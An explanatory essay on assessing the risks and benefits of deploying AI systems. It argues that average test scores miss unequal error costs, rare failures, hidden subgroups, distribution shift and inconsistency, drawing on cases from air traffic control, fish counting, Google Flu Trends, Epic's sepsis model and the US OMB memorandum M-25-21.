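# Risk/Benefit Assessment for Deploying AI Systems, and Why Average Test Scores Are Not Enough

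## What a risk/benefit assessment asks

A risk/benefit assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement about whether an organisation should use that system for a particular purpose. It weighs the system's possible benefits to the people it affects against its possible harms to them, and compares both with what those people already have. It starts before release and continues for as long as the system runs. Most published evaluations of AI measure only how often a model gives the right answer on a stored set of examples.

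### Training, test sets and the average

Most current AI systems use machine learning. Developers give a program many examples of a task instead of writing out the rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting program is called a model. To build a model that sorts photographs of skin into harmless and suspicious, developers gather photographs with a confirmed diagnosis, train the model on most of them, and keep the rest back as the test set.

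Course slides from mlfoundations (2021) describe the standard procedure. Developers collect data and split it into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second to help tune its settings, and compute accuracy on the third at the very end. They keep the parts separate because a model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on those reveals little about how it will do on new ones. The test examples matter only as stand-ins for future cases from the same source.

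To score the model, give each test case an error of 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Add up the errors and divide by the number of cases. With eᵢ for the error on case i, and n cases in all:

average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

A model that misjudges 30 of 1,000 photographs has an average error of 0.03, or an accuracy of 97%. Errors can also vary in size. For a model that predicts waiting times, eᵢ might be the number of minutes by which it missed. Both scores measure average-case performance and give every case the same weight, 1/n. In the photograph example, a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a freckle each add 0.001 to the average error.

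*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as a single trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the competing models on the test part. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share, with a common scoring rule. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, credit this practice with rapid progress in algorithms, though they think it gives too narrow a view of systems in use. The method is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. If a clinic buys a different camera, or its patients are older than the ones in the photographs, the cases in use differ from those in training and testing, which is called distribution shift.

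### Hazard, risk and benefit, with a stepladder

The vocabulary of risk comes from product safety, and a stepladder can illustrate it. Suppose a public library is deciding whether to buy one so its staff, who now stand on chairs, can reach the top shelves.

A *harm* is a bad outcome, such as a broken wrist. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, limits the word to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the British product-safety regulator, also includes psychological, social and economic harm, and even the failure to deliver a benefit. Assessments of AI systems need the wider definition because the narrower one would leave out economic harms, such as a bank's model wrongly refusing someone a loan. An assessor who uses the wider definition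 has to take care not to count a lost benefit twice, once as a harm and again as a smaller benefit.

A *hazard* is a situation or behaviour that can lead to harm, such as a ladder that wobbles on carpet. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. A broken hip is more severe than a bruise, partly because a bruise heals. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC guide, this probability depends on how often people meet the hazard, whether the dangerous event then happens (the ladder tips), and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage (a librarian grabs a shelf). The same ladder therefore carries more risk in a library where staff climb it forty times a day than in a home where it mostly stays in a cupboard.

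The manufacturer sells the ladder for an *intended use*, which covers a stated task, stated users and the people it affects. Here, the use is adult staff fetching books. The ladder's *operating conditions* are the circumstances in which it should work, such as a level floor and a load under 150 kilograms. People will stand on the top step anyway. The guide calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse and requires standards writers to plan for it.

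To reduce the risk, designers should first remove the hazard by changing the product, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. It never reaches zero, so the guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and discourages using "safe" as a loose adjective. *Risk acceptance* is the recorded decision of a named person or body that the residual risk is tolerable. Here, the head librarian signs that decision.

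A *benefit* is an improvement in outcomes for people relative to some alternative, called the *comparator*. If a library is deciding whether to buy a ladder, and its staff would otherwise climb on chairs, the comparator is climbing on chairs. The choice of comparator can reverse the verdict. The ladder adds a new way to fall when considered alone, but it may well prevent falls when compared with chairs. If the library could afford to lower its shelves, the ladder would be much harder to justify. *Net benefit* is benefit minus harm on a single scale. To compute it, someone must state an exchange rate, such as how many hours of saved staff time would offset one broken wrist.

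Rubber feet wear down, hinges loosen, and the library may move to a building with stone floors. The *lifecycle* runs from design through use and change to withdrawal, and the head librarian's signature on delivery day does not cover all of it.

### Two questions

A developer can use a test set to measure how often a model is right on held-out data, but an organisation considering the model has to decide whether to use it in a particular setting, in place of the organisation's current practice, and for how long.

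The word "system" already changes the subject. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, points out that an organisation deploys a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. A language model with an excellent score may have access to a tool that moves money, behind an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. Srivastava also separates failure from harm. A check can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and harm can occur with no failure at all, through misuse or through behaviour the designers intended. For harm that does begin with a failure, the expected loss per request is a product:

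expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

An average test error is at best an estimate of the first factor. Suppose two firms use the same customer-service model, and at each firm it wrongly grants refunds on 2 of every 100 requests. One firm's payment server rejects any refund above £50, whatever the model outputs. The other's pays immediately and without limit. The model has the same score at both firms, but the second firm could lose far more money. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the full method improves decisions, but this part is ordinary probability and does not depend on the rest.

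Requests also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) describe an assistant that is asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's returns policy that changes often, and carry out an action on a customer's account. If it makes a mistake in the note, the user rewrites a sentence, but a mistake with the account may mean doing something nobody authorised. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so they regard model scores as useful facts that are "not yet a deployment decision".

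*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) places the risk in the use of a system for a specific decision, rather than in the model itself. The size of the risk depends on how much weight the output carries beside other evidence and what follows if the decision is wrong, including whether anyone would notice the error in time. A skin-photograph model that gives a specialist a second opinion therefore poses a different risk from the same model sending patients home unseen. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act sets no uniform accuracy threshold for high-risk systems, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). The required accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the risks of deploying it. This standard is hardest to apply to a general-purpose model, which people can put to many uses its developer has not listed, because there is no single purpose to measure it against.

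A risk/benefit assessment also covers what the AI system would replace and how long the evidence stays valid. Benchmarks compare models with each other, but seldom with the staff, form or older software that a new system would replace. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) finds that managers are under pressure to justify deployments but lack evidence on whether a system creates value or merely shifts work to someone else. Test scores also have no expiry date. Srivastava proposes adding one, along with a list of the components each score depends on, so that a new tool or model version would invalidate only the evidence it affects.

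### Where the question comes from, and the steps in answering it

Medicine has weighed benefits against risks for decades. Every drug can have adverse effects, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks (*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, 2023). It applies the same test to medical devices under a rule dating from 1978 (FDA, 2012). Drug reviewers also examine the current treatment options, and may accept greater risk where patients have no other therapy. Engineers of aircraft and power plants cannot wait for accidents before estimating a failure rate, so they work through the possible failures in advance and redesign until the risk is tolerable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that machine-learning research generally does not follow this practice.

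Put together, the two traditions give an assessment of an AI system roughly this order:

1. Define the decision: the system as it will run, its intended use and operating conditions, the people it affects, and who has the authority to decide.
2. Name the comparator and find out how well it performs.
3. List the hazards, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse or from the system working as designed.
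4. Estimate the risk from each hazard and identify who would bear it.
5. Add safeguards, test whether they work, and estimate the residual risk.
6. Measure the benefit, in outcomes for people, against the comparator.
7. Weigh the benefit against the residual risk, and have a named person or body record acceptance, conditions or refusal.
8. Use staged release, in which deployment widens only when evidence from the previous stage meets a set condition.
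9. Carry out post-deployment monitoring, which means any measurement of the system and its effects in use, and reopen the decision when the system, its surroundings or the evidence changes.

The steps on hazards and safeguards follow the ISO/IEC guide closely, and they form a loop because a safeguard against one risk can create another. The guide has no separate step for measuring benefit. It treats usefulness only as one influence on how much risk people will tolerate, so the list also has to draw on the medical tradition. An assessment must also be able to end in a decision not to deploy. The interview questions in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a study of a prototype assessment framework, include whether the framework would lead to earlier shutdown of systems that nobody should build.

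### A replacement for test scores, or a use for them?

Advocates of this kind of assessment disagree about the role of test scores, but many would keep them as one input. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, keeps benchmarks but examines what claim each measurement supports, and under which conditions. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, treats scores as part of a package of evidence. On its account, a hospital should approve a triage assistant based not only on overall accuracy but also on minimum performance for each patient group, a way to pass cases to staff, and monitoring after release.

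*Position*, a paper on clinical AI for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks can be used to select candidate models but not to justify deploying them. The argument is based on experience in health care, where many systems that were accurate on past records failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proposes to rebuild the benchmark instead. It calls a benchmark complete for a decision when the same action is right for all systems with the same test evidence. If two models have identical results but an organisation should deploy one and reject the other, the benchmark is incomplete for that decision. In one of the paper's controlled settings, even zero benchmark error was enough to certify only 45.4% of candidates. The paper proposes certifying the clear cases and taking further measurements on the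 rest. In a replay on JARVIS, a materials-science database, this cut false decisions from 20.3% to 0.128%. However, a laboratory can go back and measure a missing property of a material far more easily than a hospital can measure how its doctors will react to a model's advice.

Part of the disagreement arises because test scores are used for two purposes. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo observes that a score can show developers whether they are improving a system without certifying that it is ready. Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. The old test set was therefore still reliable for choosing between models, but not for telling a buyer the error rate. A developer who misreads a score wastes a training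 run, whereas a regulator who misreads one puts at risk members of the public who had no say in the test.

The remaining dispute is narrower than the titles suggest and concerns how much a score should count once a system is being considered for deployment. The stricter view is persuasive for public benchmarks such as medical exam questions, which aren't drawn from the hospital's patients, but less so for a test set that a hospital builds from its own recent cases. Such a test can give a usable estimate of how often the model will fail at that hospital, and an assessor who ignored it would have to guess.

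## What an average test score leaves out

Two models can get the same score on a hospital's own cases and still differ enough that the hospital should buy one and refuse the other. Their errors may differ in how much harm they do and which patients they affect. One model may have rare failures that didn't show up in the test, perform worse under new conditions, or give different answers when asked the same question twice. The equipment and staff around the models may also differ.

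### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 cases and each make 200 errors, so both are 98% accurate. System A makes only small errors, such as sending a letter to the wrong department, and each costs 1 unit. System B makes 190 errors of that kind and 10 that cost 1,000 units each. The total harm is:

A: 200 × 1 = 200

B: 190 × 1 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,190

System B does about 51 times as much harm as System A at the same accuracy. Almost all of that harm comes from ten mistakes, so raising B's accuracy may hardly reduce it. If B's developers removed all 190 small errors, its accuracy would climb from 98% to 99.9%, well above A's, but the harm would fall by less than 2%.

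In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in air traffic control. They took 500 controller instructions from American and European radio traffic. Five controllers marked the parts that matter in each one, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude, the runway, or a condition like "after passing RIVER". Eight language models then had to pick out the same parts.

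The usual score for this task is F1, which combines the share of the marked parts that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Every part counts equally. The team built an alternative from severity ratings by 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. A callsign, runway or altitude has a weight of 1, a radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the control unit 0.2. For each action in an instruction,

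score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of part i, mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered that part and 0 if it did not, and ε is a tiny number (0.00001) that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is a weighted geometric mean. One missing heavy part drags the score towards zero, however many light parts the model got right. An output that changed flight level 240 to 250 scored 0.68 with an ordinary weighted average and 0.02 with the geometric one.

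The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the new measure. With the same weights in an ordinary average, it scored 0.774, slightly above its F1, so the weights alone did not cause the drop. Its score fell because, under the geometric rule, good results elsewhere can't make up for a serious miss. Adopting that rule is a judgement about how air traffic control works, and controllers seem to share it. Their acceptability ratings of 200 outputs had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the ordinary weighted average and 0.44 with F1.

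A second task used readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction so the controller can catch mistakes. The researchers wrote 1,000 of them, most with a deliberate error, and asked models whether each was correct and how dangerous any error would be. GPT-4o mini judged correctness accurately in 79.4% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 77.8%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would have chosen the worse model. The test used equal numbers of each type of readback, so these percentages don't predict how often a model would fail in live traffic. None of the models tested is among today's strongest.

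### Rare failures

System B's serious errors occur once in 1,000 cases. A test set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and B would then look just like A. Even when a test is large enough to include a rare failure, that failure barely changes the average. A fault that occurs once in a million cases adds 0.000001 to the average error, whether it delays someone by a minute or kills them. Training usually minimises average error too, and learning to handle the rare case lowers that average very little.

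The National Academies reach a similar conclusion about machine-learning components, which they say rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The best image-recognition program they cite, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They say a common requirement for safety-critical systems that include an algorithm is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The program's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher.

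That ratio is a rough comparison, because the ImageNet figure counts wrong labels on photographs, most of which would hurt nobody, while the one-in-a-billion figure describes a whole system in operation. A vehicle also sees the same obstacle in many successive frames and may recover from one wrong label. Still, no reasonable adjustment is likely to remove a factor of 30 million, and the National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone. An ordinary test set couldn't show that someone had closed it, because a system could handle a million cases without error and still have a failure rate far above one in a billion.

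### Groups hidden in the average

Overall accuracy is the accuracy for each group multiplied by that group's share of the cases, all added together. If a model is right for 99% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the test set, and for 79% of patients in the remaining 5%, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.98

About one in five patients in the smaller group gets a wrong answer, but the overall score is still 98%, the same as for systems A and B.

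Fisheries managers on the Pacific coast of North America count salmon with sonar sensors in rivers and use the counts to set harvest limits. Experts have to inspect much of the video by hand. Results on CFC22, a test set released in 2022, suggested that software could do the counting with errors ecologists would accept. *CFC26* (Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that these results did not hold when the developers tried to deploy models that had done well on the test set. The developers rebuilt the test set, expanding it from 1,567 video clips to 4,363, from eleven sites on nine rivers.

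The Klamath River supplies 53.9% of the new clips, and the Eel River supplies 27 clips, or 0.6%. If the test clips followed those proportions, fish-counting software that failed on every Eel clip would lose only 0.6 percentage points on an average over clips. The software does badly at the Eel even after training on footage from that river. Its error, the total miscount divided by the true number of fish crossing a line in the river, was 0.80 there, while it stayed below about 0.07 at two sites on the Kenai River in Alaska. The researchers therefore report results on the new test set separately for each site.

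Reporting scores by river still did not show whether the software got the fish's direction right. Managers need the net movement, which is the number of fish going upstream minus the number coming back. Suppose 60 fish swim up and 40 swim down, for a net movement of 20. If the software counts 50 each way, its counts are off by a total of 20 out of 100 crossings. That error of 0.20 looks tolerable, but the software has reported no net movement. In the 2022 score, this kind of error looked the same as harmless noise, so the researchers added a measure of directional error, which would be −1.0 in this example.

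They found almost exactly this at the Chemainus River. The training method with the lowest error on the old measure (0.39) had the worst directional error (−1.0), so a manager who chose by the old score would have picked the method that missed the net movement. Chemainus has only 22 clips and the researchers ran each experiment once, so the exact figures might differ in another run. But more data would not make the old measure show directional error, because it adds upstream and downstream errors without their signs.

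### Distribution shift

A model learns whatever patterns in its training cases go with the right answer, including patterns that hold only where or when those cases were collected. Test cases from the same source contain the same patterns, so a model that depends on them still scores well, but it fails on cases without them.

Van Horn and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift by training fish-counting software with and without footage from the test river. At the Mad River in California, the error was 0.33 with that footage and 0.80 without it, so most of the error on the unfamiliar river came from distribution shift. At the Eel, the error was high either way, probably because the fish are small and the sonar has to cover a long range. Adding local footage would therefore help a manager a lot on the Mad but little on the Eel. A single score from an unfamiliar river would not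 show which of the two problems caused the error.

Google Flu Trends shows how cases can also change over time. Google built it to estimate, from people's searches, how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. The estimates were meant to match reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive about two weeks late. The developers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they rose and fell with the seasons. The developers had to weed out searches about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the winter pattern.

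Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the model's flu estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–13 season it predicted more than double the CDC's figure. Google's search engine had changed by then. It was suggesting extra search terms by June 2011, and by February 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, attributes the errors at least partly to such changes, and also to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports.

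Comparing Google's model with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem. A projection from the CDC's own delayed reports had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two cut the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information, and the tool might have succeeded as a supplement to the official reports. Google announced further changes in October 2013 and stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

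### Inconsistency across repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. An average score of 97% could come from a steady model that always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong, or from an erratic model that has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If both answer every question four times, the steady model is right all four times on 97% of the questions, and the erratic model on about 88.5% (0.97⁴).

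Staff can learn which questions the steady model gets wrong and avoid using it for those, but asking it the same question again would not help because it would repeat its mistake. The erratic model could get any question wrong, but asking it several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

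One reason the Google researchers chose each starting question was that at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. This bias has less effect on the comparison between one try and several, because both figures come from the same questions.

*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions about land change in satellite images, provides another case. Each model answered 226 questions three times, which makes 678 answers. Adding up the published counts shows three models with practically the same average, about 81%:

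| Model | Right answers out of 678 | Questions right all three times | Questions right once or twice | Questions never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 549 | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 548 | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 547 | 154 | 49 | 23 |

GPT-6 Astra is the most predictable of the three models. DeepSeek Flash's answers vary between tries on nearly three times as many questions, but it also has the fewest questions it never gets right. An organisation that can easily check answers might prefer to run DeepSeek Flash several times, while one that has to act on the first answer has reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra. Three tries is a small sample, though, and a model that was right three times may fail on the fourth.

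### The model and the system around it

Safety engineers rarely expect one component to be reliable enough alone. The National Academies suggest adding radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for when a camera fails, or having the image-recognition component report its own uncertainty so that the system can fall back on something else. If each layer of protection failed 3% of the time and the layers failed independently, the chance of six layers all failing together would be 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion. Independence is hard to achieve, since heavy rain can affect several sensors at once, but the calculation shows that a model with a mediocre score can be part of a very safe system.

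A system can also perform worse than its score suggests because of where it is used, as hospitals found with a warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model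 caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic's arithmetic was correct, but a member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model can gain accuracy from those orders without giving the doctors new information. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

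Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version in live use at four American health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers also checked whether the average hid worse performance for some groups, and found no major gap by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain.

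The improved score still shows little about how many false alarms nurses would face. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of those encounters involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged about 17% of the rest. Out of 10,000 encounters, it would correctly flag 246 and wrongly flag about 1,630, so only 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. That share ranged from 13% to 26% across the four sites. A higher AUC didn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85 but sepsis was more than three times as common.

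Laboratory routines also affected the result. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour before any blood count was available, and the researchers excluded them. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all cases. A hospital could raise that overall percentage by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

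By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 study did not measure whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes. Measuring that would require a trial.

### The case for test sets

People found most of these gaps by building better test sets, such as the air-traffic instructions, the easy exam and the new fish clips. Without these test sets, the criticisms of average scores would be mostly guesswork.

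Test sets also cost less than the alternatives. Google's researchers could put the same 544 questions to 18 models, but running 18 hospital trials to choose a chatbot would be impractical. The results are comparable because every model gets the same cases, and other people can repeat and correct the test because the cases are saved in a file. When Van Horn and colleagues relabelled the footage from one site in the 2022 test set, they found 55.1% more fish tracks than in the original labels. An error of that size in a one-off field trial might never have been noticed. Although the results in the field disappointed them, they credit shared test sets with real advances, and the 2022 version with showing that automatic counting was feasible.

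Perhaps the best argument for using average test scores is that rankings often carry over to new data even when the scores do not, as in the ImageNet retest that Koyejo cites. Similarly, the AUC of Epic's software differed a good deal between four health systems, but the second version beat the first at all of them.

Rankings carry over best when the new cases call for the same ability as the old ones, and less reliably when the decision depends on something the test did not measure. In the air-traffic evaluation, GPT-5.1 came second on F1 but fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the controllers' measure. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* found a larger reversal in its materials data. The benchmark ranked models by their predictions of one property, while the decision depended on another, and in all 50 splits of the data the model with the best benchmark score was not the best for the decision.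 The paper's simulations show the same mismatch, but it also appeared in 72% of the control runs, so chance accounts for a good part of it in the simulations.

### Worst-case testing

Another remedy is to ignore the average and judge a system by its worst result. The tester lists the groups, conditions or attacks the system might face, measures its performance on each, and reports the lowest score. The strict score in *Humanity's First Exam* partly works this way, because one wrong answer fails a whole family of questions. Worst-case testing handles several of the gaps well. It would rank system A above system B, because A's worst error costs 1 and B's costs 1,000. It would also have put the Eel River at the top of the fish report.

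The results depend heavily on what the tester puts on the list. A tester who had never thought of a change in Google's search engine would not have tested for it. Figures for small groups also vary widely by chance, so the lowest of many such figures will often look alarming. The fish data include six clips from the Dungeness River, so a bad result there might mean that the software works poorly on that river or that one clip was unusual.

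The more serious objection is that worst-case testing counts failures and ignores benefits. A system that refuses every request would pass perfectly because it never gives a harmful answer, even though it helps nobody. Worst-case testing also doesn't compare a system with what it would replace. Suppose the staff whose work system B would take over make 170 errors with a harm of 1 and 30 with a harm of 1,000 in every 10,000 cases. Their total harm is 30,170, and B would reduce it to 10,190. System A would reduce it further, but if A is not for sale, B would still prevent about two-thirds of the present harm. A worst-case test shows no difference between B and the staff, because the worst error has a harm of 1,000 either way.

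A system's worst plausible error is a good basis for setting limits, but not for the whole deployment decision. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, an organisation may reasonably refuse any system whose worst plausible error exceeds some fixed size, and then compare the benefits and harms of the remaining systems.

### Which gaps a better test set could close

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* proves that when two systems have identical test results but call for different decisions, no formula applied to those results can distinguish them. In that case, someone has to measure something else. Some gaps in an average score can be filled by a different calculation from the same results. Others need new data, and a few need evidence that no stored set of cases can contain.

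When some errors are more serious than others, testers mainly need a new calculation, as long as the test records the type of each error and people who know the work can agree on how serious each type is. Chang and colleagues showed that developers can also take this seriousness into account in training. When they gave extra weight to the critical parts of an instruction while training a small model, it scored 0.686 on the controllers' measure, compared with 0.515 after ordinary training, and its F1 also improved. To find differences between groups that the average hides, testers need little more than a breakdown of existing results, provided that the test set records the groups and contains enough cases from each. Inconsistency is even easier to measure, since testers can ask every question several times.

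Testing for distribution shift requires the right kind of new data. Testing on rivers left out of training, or on footage recorded later than the training footage, gives a fair idea of how software will cope with differences the developers already know about. These tests cannot cover changes made after testing, such as Google's redesign of its search page.

The kind of measurement added can matter more than the number. In the paper's replay on Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, the task was to predict the result of one test from seven others. Adding one more test settled only 5.64% of the compounds, and adding two settled 6.58%. A model given the seven results and a description of each compound's chemical structure settled 92.0% and was wrong on 0.95%.

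Larger test sets can reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, as system B's does, but they can't measure failure rates near one in a billion. For failures that rare, engineers have to rely on scenarios, safeguards and knowledge of how the system works.

Developers can run the complete software, with its tools, permissions and safeguards, on stored cases, which would catch many failures that a test of the model alone would miss. But stored cases cannot show how people will respond to the system. Researchers cannot tell from past patients' records what a nurse would have done after the thirtieth false alarm, or whether a doctor would have treated a patient sooner if the system had been in use. To learn that, they have to observe people working with the system and compare their results with those of people working without it.

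## Choosing a framework and defining the decision

Before an organisation can compare people working with an AI system to people working without it, it has to decide which system it is considering, for whom, and in place of what. It also needs a framework, a written set of questions for the assessment with rules about who answers them and what happens if the answers are bad. A memorandum to US federal agencies is a useful framework to start with because it is binding, its main deadline passed on April 3, 2026, and agencies have to publish some of what they did in response, so outsiders can see how it works in practice.

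### The US memorandum, field by field

In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB wants agencies to adopt AI faster, but it requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who keeps receiving benefits. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

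Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must complete an impact assessment with seven fields. A tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can illustrate these fields. VA staff must complete a memorandum for each toxic exposure claim, and the tool drafts answers from the veteran's records. According to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), VA reports that the tool is 98.12% accurate. VA also says the tool has helped with more than 181,000 forms and saved an estimated 54,581 working hours, or about 18 minutes per form.

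The form begins with the system's purpose and its expected benefit over the agency's existing process, which the assessor supports with figures or a qualitative analysis. VA's estimate of saved hours fits well because it compares doing the work with and without the tool. The accuracy figure is harder to use, since staff presumably made mistakes before the tool arrived. If 98.12% refers to whole forms, about 3,400 of the 181,000 contained an error. To know whether veterans are better off, a reader would need the old error rate and the share of the tool's errors that staff catch. OMB's wording also lets an agency describe the benefit without giving any numbers.

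The assessor then describes the data behind the system and explains why it suits the purpose. An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows why an agency should write this down. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its workload, all of which draw on an internal data warehouse. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the IRS advises staff on the warehouse's web page not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The data may still have been good enough, but someone completing this field properly would have had to explain why.

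Another field covers the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the effects of "using or not using AI". Not using a system can also hurt people, for instance if veterans wait longer for a decision. The field does not mention physical safety, although a danger to health can make a use high-impact. An assessor who read the wording narrowly could describe how a diagnostic tool might leak patients' data but leave out the cancers it might miss. The testing and risk-mitigation plans that OMB requires separately should cover missed cancers, but a careful agency would include both risks in the assessment.

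The cost field covers direct costs, such as a licence fee, and expected savings. The hours a veteran spends appealing a wrong decision would have to go under the tool's effects. The agency must also schedule reassessments and repeat the assessment after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations or documents misleading. VA would therefore have to reassess its tool if it started using it on a very different kind of claim.

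Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and their comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to give the job of accepting risk to officials at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the results of the work. These officials understand the task, but they also get credit for the hours the system saves, while people outside the agency bear the effects of many of its errors. OMB does not specify how much benefit justifies a given harm or set a maximum for residual risk, so much depends on the signatory's judgement.

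The assessment is one of seven minimum practices. The others are testing before deployment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

An agency must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. It must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risks. This puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the system running. An agency can lawfully avoid some or all of the practices by running a pilot, granting a waiver or deciding that the use is not high-impact.

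A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, let people who may deal with the system opt out. The exemption makes sense because agencies often need a small trial to get the evidence for a good assessment. But OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a "limited" pilot at a large airport could affect more people than full deployment in a small office.

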